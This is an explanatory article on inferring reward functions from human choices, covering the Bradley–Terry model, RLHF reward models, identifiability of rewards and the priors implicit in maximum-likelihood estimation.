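# Maximum likelihood and uniform priors in reward inference from human feedback

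## What does it take to infer a reward function from human choices?

Reward inference means working backwards from people's choices to a *reward function* that would explain them. A reward function gives each outcome, or each response from a language model, a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, normally starts from a reward function and looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions or responses, that collects as much reward as possible. Reward inference instead starts from choices and looks for the reward function, because for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task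 will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

To infer a reward function from human choices, a researcher has to assume something about how people choose and then pick one reward function, since many usually explain the same choices. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. This method has no term that favours one well-fitting reward function over another. Whether that is the same as treating them all as equally likely depends on the details of the set-up.

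In games and robotics, a reward function usually scores single steps, and the reward of a whole sequence of behaviour (a *trajectory*) is the sum of its step rewards, often with later steps counting for less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) uses a simpler setup for language models, treating a complete response as a single action. The model receives a prompt and produces a response, the response gets one reward, and the episode ends. Below, r(A) is the reward of a whole option A, whether A is a trajectory or a response.

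Most of the data are demonstrations or pairwise comparisons. In a *demonstration*, a person does the task, and *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations. In a *pairwise comparison*, a person looks at two outcomes and picks the better one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) mainly uses comparisons. It fits a reward function to them and then trains a policy on that function. Comparing outcomes takes little effort, and the person doesn't need to be able to do the task. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds per answer on average, and spent between half an hour and five hours on a task.

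A demonstration gives more information than a comparison because the demonstrator implicitly rejects every other way of doing the task, while a comparison involves only two options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) simulated both types of feedback in small grid worlds and let an algorithm request whichever would rule out the most candidate reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

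### A model of noisy choice

If people always took the best option, each choice would be a hard constraint: the chosen option has at least as much reward as any alternative. People slip, though, and under hard constraints a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual remedy is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. For an option c from a set of options C,

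P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every c′ in C.

The coefficient β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from the idea of a person who settles for "good enough". They fix only how far the person falls short of the best option on average and assume as little as possible about everything else, which formally means taking the distribution with the greatest entropy. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives an older derivation, in which the person perceives each option's value with some random error and chooses whichever looks best. Errors that follow a Gumbel distribution,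 a particular bell-like curve, yield the Boltzmann formula exactly, while normally distributed errors yield a different formula, the Thurstone model. Neither derivation is evidence that people really choose this way, and part of the formula's appeal is that its gradients are easy to compute.

Now let the set contain just two options, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))].

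Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of β·[r(A) − r(B)]. Researchers commonly set β to 1 at this point, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β. What remains is the *Bradley–Terry model*,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

or, put differently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards. Equal rewards give a coin flip, a lead of 1 gives A about 73% of the choices, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the probability that one beats the other. Only gaps count, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction.

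### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the same formula covers a good deal more than comparisons. They call a piece of human behaviour a *reward-rational choice* if it can pass for a Boltzmann-rational choice from some set of options, where the set may be implicit. The modeller has to supply the set C, and also a *grounding function* ψ that turns each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function over trajectories cannot score a sentence or the press of a button. The likelihood then has the form

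P(c | r) ∝ exp(β·r(ψ(c))).

In a comparison, the choice set C is the pair on the screen, and ψ maps each option to itself. For a demonstration, C is every trajectory the person could have produced. When a person can switch a robot off, C contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. ψ maps pressing the button to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing to whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing the button therefore amounts to choosing the first trajectory over the second in a comparison. If the choices are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply, so a researcher can combine demonstrations, comparisons and button presses in one likelihood.

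The scheme is difficult to apply in practice. The denominator for a demonstration is a sum over all possible behaviours, and Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that this sum is hard to work with when the space is very large and the reward function is non-linear. Their method assumes only that a demonstration is better than the trajectories the system has actually produced. An implicit set is also a guess about what the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can make the inference inaccurate.

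Putting the sum of rewards in the exponent is a further assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, describes two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it; in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the crash falls outside it, yet most viewers would presumably prefer the second. The paper replaces the sum of rewards with *regret*, the amount by which a clip's decisions fall short of optimal ones, and this predicted people's preferences better in a grid-world task. The two models make the same predictions for clips that begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the objection matters more in robotics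 than in language-model training.

### From comparisons to a training loss

Suppose labelers compare three responses, A, B and C. A beats B in two comparisons out of three, and B beats C in three out of four. Write a, b and c for the three rewards. The probability of all seven answers is a product with one factor for each:

L = σ(a − b)² · σ(b − a) · σ(b − c)³ · σ(c − b).

This is the *likelihood* of the reward function, the probability of the observed choices if that reward function were the true one. It differs from the probability that the reward function is true, which also depends on a prior. A reward function that scores all three responses alike gives every choice a probability of 1/2, so its likelihood is 1/128. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a higher likelihood, about 1/66. The likelihood is highest when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones, with σ(a − b) = 2/3 and σ(b −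 c) = 3/4, which means a − b = log 2 and b − c = log 3. Setting c to 0 gives b ≈ 1.10 and a ≈ 1.79, and a likelihood of 1/64.

Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward for a computer, so in practice one takes the logarithm and flips the sign:

loss(r) = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), with the sum running over the comparisons.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the rewards that maximise the likelihood also minimise this loss, and averaging over the comparisons instead of summing does not change which rewards those are. Machine-learning papers call it the cross-entropy loss, and Knox and colleagues state that minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. In the example, the losses are 4.85 for indifference, 4.19 for the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 4.16 for the best fit. Seven comparisons hardly separate the last two, but maximum likelihood still selects the best fit.

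For language models, a *reward model* replaces a table of rewards. It is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, but the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch prevented this.

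Christiano and colleagues changed the likelihood to account for people occasionally pressing the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, no matter how much the two options differ in reward. The predicted probability that a person prefers one option therefore never exceeds 95%.

### Prior and posterior

Maximum likelihood returns one reward function and no record of how close the others came. Bayes' rule keeps them all in play. With D for the observed choices,

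P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D).

P(r) is the *prior*, a probability distribution over reward functions before anyone sees the choices. P(D | r) is the likelihood again. P(r | D) is the *posterior*, the distribution after the update. P(D) is the same for every r and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

In the example above, the seven comparisons are twice as likely under the best fit as under indifference, the hypothesis that the three responses are equally good. If these are the only two candidates, someone who starts with even odds ends up giving the best fit a probability of 2/3, while someone who starts 80% sure of indifference still gives indifference a probability of 2/3.

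A training procedure often can't use a full posterior, and there are two common ways to reduce it to a single reward function. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the candidate with the highest posterior probability, which here is the best fit for the first person and indifference for the second. The *posterior mean* averages the reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability, so response A gets a reward of about 1.19 from the first person and 0.60 from the second. When the candidates form a continuum, as the weights of a network do, the prior and posterior are densities and the MAP estimate is the point of highest density. If the prior density is flat, that point is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, but whether a prior is flat depends on how the reward functions are parameterized.

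Exact Bayesian inference is rarely feasible here because computing P(D) requires summing or integrating over every reward function under consideration. According to Jeon and colleagues, some work on inverse reinforcement learning performed the full update, but later work often computes only the maximum-likelihood estimate, more recently for neural network weights.

### Where the estimate goes

Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, in three steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to labelers' rankings on 33,000 prompts. In the last step they trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that came with no human labels at all, and the reward model scored every response. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy π received

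r(x, y) − λ·log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is now the reward model's estimate and π₀ is the model from the first step. The subtracted term is a *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the policy's distribution of responses moves from that of the reference policy π₀, and λ sets its strength. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

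The third step therefore applies the estimated reward function to responses that no labeler has compared. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the mismatch between fitting a reward function to predict comparisons and then training a policy to maximise it. Two reward functions can have the same loss on the comparisons but rank the responses that the policy later finds differently. Which one the fitting procedure returns then affects what the policy learns.

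All of these formulas also contain a single reward function r, as if one person had made every choice. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, and to save money they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Researchers can learn a separate reward function for each labeler, but Kaufmann and colleagues find it more common to fit one to the whole group. Disagreement between labelers then affects the likelihood in the same way as noise in one person's choices. If 70% of labelers always choose A and 30% always choose B, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is log(7/3), about 0.85, the same as for one person who mildly prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time.

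Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when standard preference learning pools the choices of differing labelers, it implicitly combines them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above an alternative. Borda count ignores how much the outcome matters to each voter, so a minority with a great deal at stake counts only in proportion to its size. It also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, since doing so can shift the learned reward model in their favor.

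## How many reward functions fit the same choices?

One reason several reward functions can fit the same choices is that there are too few comparisons. In the earlier example, the rewards 2, 1, 0 fit the seven comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting rewards did. But those rewards predict that A beats B 73% of the time, while the best fit predicts 67%, so a thousand more comparisons of A with B would normally tell them apart.

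In other cases, two reward functions make the same predictions, as 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5 do, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. A reward function is *partially identifiable* from some kind of data if even an unlimited supply would leave more than one candidate. Careless collection can have a similar effect, for instance if the longer response in every pair is also the more accurate one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what most of the usual kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function.

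### Reward functions that make a policy optimal

An early result concerns a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Take an environment with a finite number of states. For each action a, a matrix P_a lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and R is a list with one reward per state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. If P_π is the matrix of moves under a policy π, the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from each state is

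V = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + … = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every state. This is the form in which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. The expression is the difference between P_πV, the average value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and P_aV, the average if it takes action a once and then goes back to the policy. So the condition means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better state.

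Setting R to zero everywhere makes the left-hand side zero for any matrices, so the all-zero reward function makes every policy optimal and is consistent with any demonstration. A constant reward has the same effect, because every state then has the same value. The condition is also linear in R, so doubling a solution or adding two solutions together gives another solution. Ng and Russell call this *degeneracy* and suggest choosing a solution that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives.

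A constant reward fits any set of choices only if we assume the demonstrator is perfect. A Boltzmann-rational person with a constant reward would choose at random, so if someone keeps heading for the same place, that is evidence against a constant reward. A constant reward also can't explain all behavior in maximum-entropy models, which are closely related to the Boltzmann model. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) complain that the constant-reward example has given the false impression that no reward function is identifiable.

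### A separate constant for every prompt

Comparisons have a blind spot of their own. Let r(x, A) be the reward of response A to prompt x, and add to it any number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes

σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

which is what it was before. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, say +100 for every cooking question and −40 for every legal one, because labelers compare responses to the same prompt and never a recipe with a legal opinion.

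This does no harm to the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. With λ and π₀ as before, it is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to x. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(c(x)/λ). It multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the factor cancels. The constant does matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. A filter that discards every response with a reward below zero might throw away all the legal answers and keep all the recipes, good and bad. One remedy, which Li and Yan use in their objective, is to subtract the average reward of some fixed policy on the same prompt.

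Comparisons can detect a rescaling of the rewards only if β is known. With β fixed at 1, for example, doubling every reward raises a 73% preference to 88%. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the trained policy as halving λ.

### Potential shaping

When a task takes several steps, it's possible to change the reward function much more drastically without changing the best behaviour. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, with zero for the states in which the task ends. Then replace the reward for each move by

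R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. This is *potential shaping*.

Suppose a robot starts at a depot and has to reach a kitchen, either directly or through a corridor. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potentials be 2 for the depot, 8 for the corridor and 0 for the kitchen, where the task ends.

| | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
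| Depot to corridor | 0 | 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 4 | 4 + 0 − 8 = −4 |
| Total for the direct route | 1 | −1 |
| Total through the corridor | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0 |

The corridor route is better by exactly 1 under both reward functions, even though the original rewards the robot for moving from the corridor to the kitchen and the shaped version penalizes it for the same move. The corridor's potential cancels because it adds 0.5 × 8 when the robot enters and subtracts 0.5 × 8 when it leaves. Only the depot's potential remains, and it subtracts the same 2 points from every route that starts there.

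*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to have this property without further knowledge of the environment. Adding the constant c(x) is a simple case of potential shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the response ends the episode, giving the prompt a potential of −c(x) adds c(x) to the reward of every response.

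### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues assume that the environment is known, that people's behavior matches the model exactly, and that the data are unlimited. They then ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same.

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour, however short | None, except to the rewards of impossible moves |
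| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential for every starting state; any change to moves the agent can never reach |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | All potential shaping; shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average; any change to moves the agent can never reach |
| Demonstrations by a perfect person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |

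The rows are ordered from the least ambiguous data to the most ambiguous. The paper calls one source no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that produce the same data from the first source also produce the same data from the second. Anything calculated from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so further processing can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same data.

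People who make mistakes give more information about their rewards than people who don't, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much reward they lose by making them. A perfect demonstrator would take the corridor whether the robot's direct route had a reward of 1 or −100. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would take the corridor about 73% of the time if the direct route had a reward of 1, and practically always if it had a reward of −100.

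The same holds for comparisons. If people never err, they give the same answer whether one option's reward is higher by 0.1 or by 10, so their answers show only the order of the rewards. In every environment, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves error-free comparisons unchanged. In some environments, so does any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

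But this extra information is only as reliable as the model of human error. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the precise form of the Boltzmann noise, and on seeing each pair of trajectories so often that the exact choice probabilities are known. Most pairs used to train InstructGPT's reward model had a single labeler, so the model had to estimate these probabilities by generalising from similar pairs. An unknown pattern of human error would also add a large ambiguity.

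The first row of the table needs a similar caution, because it allows comparisons between a single move and no behaviour at all, which few labelers could make sense of. In such a comparison, the log-odds of preferring the move equal its reward. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens if the clips must have some minimum length, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

Some sources can't be ranked because each reveals differences between reward functions that the other misses. Exact scores for whole trajectories miss some potential shaping but reveal when reward has moved from one possible result of an action to another. The expected total reward of each action in each state reveals that shaping but misses the moved reward. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, but most common sources miss similar things when they all come from one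 environment.

### Does the ambiguity matter?

A reward function is usually a means to a policy, and it's often enough to learn any reward function that leads to the right one. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the thing one wants to compute, such as the optimal policy. The data are good enough if, for all pairs of reward functions,

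f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the robot stays in the same building with the same discount factor, it takes the corridor under both reward functions in the shaping example, so the ambiguity between them is harmless. The ambiguity left by most data sources is also harmless when the goal is to find an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data.

Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they show only the order of the outcomes, which isn't always enough to tell which action is best. Suppose that one action always leads to an outcome worth 1, and another leads to a coin flip between outcomes worth 0 and 3. The coin flip is better, with an average of 1.5. If the best outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the coin flip would average only 0.75 and the first action would be better.

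Passing the test for an optimal policy may also give limited reassurance, since reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum. Each time a robot takes the direct route, it loses 1 point compared with the best route if the direct route is worth 1, and 102 points if it is worth −100. Perfect demonstrations fit both values because they never take the direct route. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

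The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. Suppose that a robot's shortcut leads to a dry floor half the time and a puddle half the time, with a reward of 4 for the dry floor and 0 for the puddle, for an average of 2. Rewards of −10 for the dry floor and 14 for the puddle have the same average, so demonstrations in this building fit both. If someone then repairs a pipe and the shortcut leads to a dry floor 90% of the time, the original rewards average 3.6 and the alternative rewards average −7.6. A robot with the alternative rewards would avoid the shortcut even though it has improved.

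Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of average rewards for the actions in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old demonstrations and yields exactly those averages wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, even slightly. The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state; if they depend only on the current state and action, reward can't be shifted between possible next states. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons of trajectories, because a person who compares two trajectories sees where each action led. But comparisons give no information about transitions that were unreachable in the old environment. If the new environment consists largely of those, the learned rewards will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

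Potential shaping that is harmless under one discount factor can also lead to the wrong policy under another. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the depot example and the rewards in the table stay the same, the corridor route is worth 3.6 under the original rewards and the direct route is still worth 1. Under the shaped rewards, the corridor route is worth 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 and the direct route −1, so the robot switches to the wrong route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slightly wrong assumption about the demonstrator's discount factor, or about how the environment works, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) concludes that when the reward functions that fit the demonstrations imply different policies in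 a new setting, one needs an additional rule for choosing which policy to deploy.

### What more environments can settle

If two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in a new environment, watching the person there should help to decide between them. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), most earlier work had used data from one fixed environment to imitate behaviour there. Amin and Singh had already asked how much of the ambiguity would disappear if a researcher could choose the environments.

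Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. In their set-up each state has one reward, and two reward functions are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational*, and no experiment can remove it. They also class the constant reward as a representational ambiguity. Every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward, so no series of observations can rule it out. They therefore count an algorithm as successful if it can recover every reward function except the constant ones, up to scale and shift.

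*Experimental* ambiguity remains when reward functions that aren't equivalent all explain the behaviour seen so far. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in the original maze. Moving the walls reveals that y does have a reward, and in a further maze the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which bounds how much more x is worth.

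A researcher with complete control over the environment can remove experimental ambiguity to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best state by pairing off the candidates and letting the agent choose one from each pair, which halves the number of candidates each round. A similar search finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The researcher raises α if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. One environment can include the gambles for all states, so for d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

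Real researchers have far less control, and Amin and Singh also studied one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The researcher observed the agent's complete policy in a single maze and used a standard rule, based on Ng and Russell's, to pick one of the reward functions that fit the policy. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the rule, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5. Amin and Singh also proved that when the researcher can try several mazes, a greedy strategy of always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

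Whether a difference between reward functions is merely representational depends on which reward functions are allowed. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, which excludes all potential shaping except a constant shift, because the shaping term also depends on the next state. If rewards may depend on the next state, observing behaviour in more environments with the same discount factor cannot rule out potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an intermediate case, in which rewards depend on the state and the action and the demonstrator's behaviour is noisy in a known way. In this case, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant.

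## Does maximum likelihood treat all reward functions as equally likely?

Maximum likelihood has no prior, and people often describe it as treating every reward function as equally likely before the choices come in. A short proof supports them. Let w be the list of numbers that specifies a reward function, such as the rewards in a table or the weights of a network. Let the prior density have the same value k everywhere in some set W, and zero elsewhere. Inside W, Bayes' rule gives

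p(w | D) = P(D | w)·k / P(D).

Neither k nor P(D) depends on w, so the posterior density is the likelihood multiplied by a constant, and both are highest at the same w. The MAP estimate under a constant density is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, as long as that estimate lies in W. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) states this result for sports ratings, with teams in place of responses and the logarithm of a team's strength in place of the reward. Researchers have also used this result to recast earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as MAP estimation with a flat prior.

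The proof shows that using a flat prior and reporting the highest point of the posterior gives the maximum likelihood estimate. It doesn't show that a person who uses maximum likelihood must hold a flat prior. It also doesn't specify which numbers w the prior is flat in, and a single pair of responses is enough to show how much that choice matters.

### One pair on three scales

Suppose labelers compare A and B four times and choose A three times. Let θ be the probability of choosing A, and let γ now stand for the reward difference r(A) − r(B) instead of the discount factor. In the Bradley–Terry model θ = σ(γ), or equivalently γ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). The likelihood is

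L = θ³(1 − θ).

As before, the likelihood is highest where the predicted frequency matches the observed one, at θ = 0.75, which corresponds to γ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Maximizing over γ gives the same answer as maximizing over θ, because each θ has exactly one γ and the two give the data the same probability.

A density changes when we convert it from θ to γ, because it is probability per unit of length and the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.60 raises γ by about 0.4, while raising θ from 0.89 to 0.99 raises γ by 2.5. A prior that is flat in θ gives each of these intervals a probability of 10%, but on the γ scale the second 10% is spread over six times the length, so its density is much lower. Multiplying a density in θ by dθ/dγ = θ(1 − θ) gives the density in γ.

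If the prior is flat in θ, the posterior density on the θ scale is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), and its peak, or *mode*, is at θ = 0.75. On the γ scale, the same posterior has a density proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)², with its mode at θ = 2/3, or γ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Any range of preferences has the same posterior probability on both scales, but the mode depends on the scale.

If the prior is instead flat in γ, the posterior density on the γ scale peaks at the maximum-likelihood answer, θ = 0.75. On the θ scale, the posterior density is proportional to θ², so it peaks at θ = 1, where nobody could ever choose B. The table also includes Jeffreys' prior, explained below under indifference, and a third scale, the odds θ/(1 − θ). Each entry is the θ at which the posterior density peaks.

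| Prior | Peak on the θ scale | Peak on the γ scale | Peak on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in θ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Flat in γ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On the odds scale, all three priors put the peak at indifference between A and B, even though A won three comparisons out of four. The three agree exactly only because of the numbers in this example. Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, give a starker case with one observation and a prior flat in θ. In terms of comparisons, if A wins the only one, the mode corresponds to θ = 1 on the θ scale, θ = 2/3 on the γ scale and θ = 1/3 on the odds scale, which would make B the better response. Posterior means have a similar problem, because the average of γ doesn't generally correspond to the average of θ.

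So two different priors, one flat in θ and one flat in γ, both reproduce maximum likelihood, each on its own scale. Almost any other prior also does so on some scale. For example, a person who is nearly certain that A and B are equally good might have a normal prior for γ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. On the γ scale, their MAP estimate after the four comparisons is about 0.01. But we can relabel each γ by its *quantile*, the share of the prior probability that lies below it. Every prior with a smooth, positive density is flat on its own quantile scale, so by the proof above, the MAP estimate on that scale is the maximum-likelihood estimate, γ = 1.10. This is 11 standard deviations from the mean of the person's prior, and they think it practically impossible that γ is anywhere near it. So the fact that maximum likelihood matches a MAP estimate under some flat prior is no evidence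 about what anyone believes.

Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, reach maximum likelihood from a prior of any shape by another route. They measure the evidence for a hypothesis by how much the data raise its probability, and so divide the posterior by the prior:

p(w | D) / p(w) = P(D | w) / P(D).

Dividing the posterior by the prior cancels the prior, so the w with the highest ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the earlier example of seven comparisons, the person who began with even odds raised the probability of the best fit from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 1.33. The person who began 80% sure of indifference raised it from 1/5 to 1/3, a factor of 1.67. The data supported the best fit in both cases, although the second person still thought indifference more likely. On this reading, maximum likelihood picks the reward function whose probability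 the data raised by the largest factor, which need not be the most probable one.

### What a flat prior over rewards implies

A flat prior on γ can imply that labelers probably have strong preferences. Suppose γ is uniform between −10 and 10. Labelers choose one response more than 95% of the time whenever γ is above ln 19 ≈ 2.94 or below −2.94, and these two regions make up about 71% of the range. Before seeing any comparisons, someone with this prior therefore believes there is about a 71% chance that labelers favor one response that strongly. Under a prior flat in θ, the chance is 10%.

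Widening the range makes the prior more extreme. Between −100 and 100, the figure is 97%. A flat density on the whole line has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call it an *improper* prior. As the range grows towards the whole line, nearly all of the probability moves to pairs on which labelers hardly ever disagree, even though Whelan notes that the improper prior flat in γ is described as "total ignorance".

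The two priors imply different rates of agreement between labelers, which researchers can check. If two labelers judge the same pair independently, they agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². This probability averages 90% under a prior flat in γ from −10 to 10, and 67% under a prior flat in θ. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. A prior flat in γ would give that figure only if its range stopped near ±3.5. Choosing the limits of a flat prior in γ therefore means assuming how often people disagree.

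A person can use maximum likelihood without holding such views. They can set the log prior to zero in a program that maximises posteriors and get the maximum-likelihood estimate, using the flat prior only as a step in the calculation. Someone who believes the prior should also accept bets at its odds before the data arrive, and afterwards use the whole posterior, not just its peak. In the 3-in-4 example, someone who believed in a prior flat in γ would still give B a 1 in 8 chance of being the better response. Their average estimate of the reward difference would be 1.5, well above the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.10, because the posterior has a long tail of large differences. Someone who believed in a prior flat in θ would put the chance for B at 19% and the average difference at 0.83.

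### The principle of indifference

The idea that ignorance calls for equal probabilities is much older than reward inference. Laplace built his theory of probability on equally possible cases, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the idea its present name, the *principle of indifference*, in 1921. Keynes wrote that if no known reason favours one of several alternatives over another, they have equal probabilities relative to that knowledge. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes immediately warned that the rule may lead to contradictions.

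The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. The same cubes have a face area of at most 1/4 square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are. The description of the factory gives no reason to choose one of these measures over the others. The same problem arises with the choice probability, the reward difference and the odds. Each is a legitimate way to describe how strongly people prefer A, but a prior can be flat in at most one of them.

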